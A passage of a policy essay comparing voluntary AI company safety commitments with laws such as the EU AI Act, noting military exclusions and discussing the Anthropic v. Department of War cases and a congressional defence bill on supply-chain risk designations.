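Only the two laws give enforcement to someone who is neither bound by the norm nor free to drop it. But they took years of politics to produce or will take years to amend, while companies wrote and revised their own commitments within months. That speed is useful when a new danger appears, because a company can stop a kind of test on the day it goes wrong and a legislature can't. A sensible arrangement would let companies add safeguards at once but require outside approval before they remove one.

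Neither law does much to restrain armies. The AI Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state has little power over the Pentagon. The courts in the Anthropic cases decided how the government could treat a supplier, but they did not rule on whether the government may build autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance with AI.

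That leaves Congress. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in July contained language to stop the government from designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law would make it safer for a supplier to refuse, but the Pentagon could still buy the same capability from a company that agrees. To bind the military to either of Anthropic's limits, Congress would have to put that limit into law.
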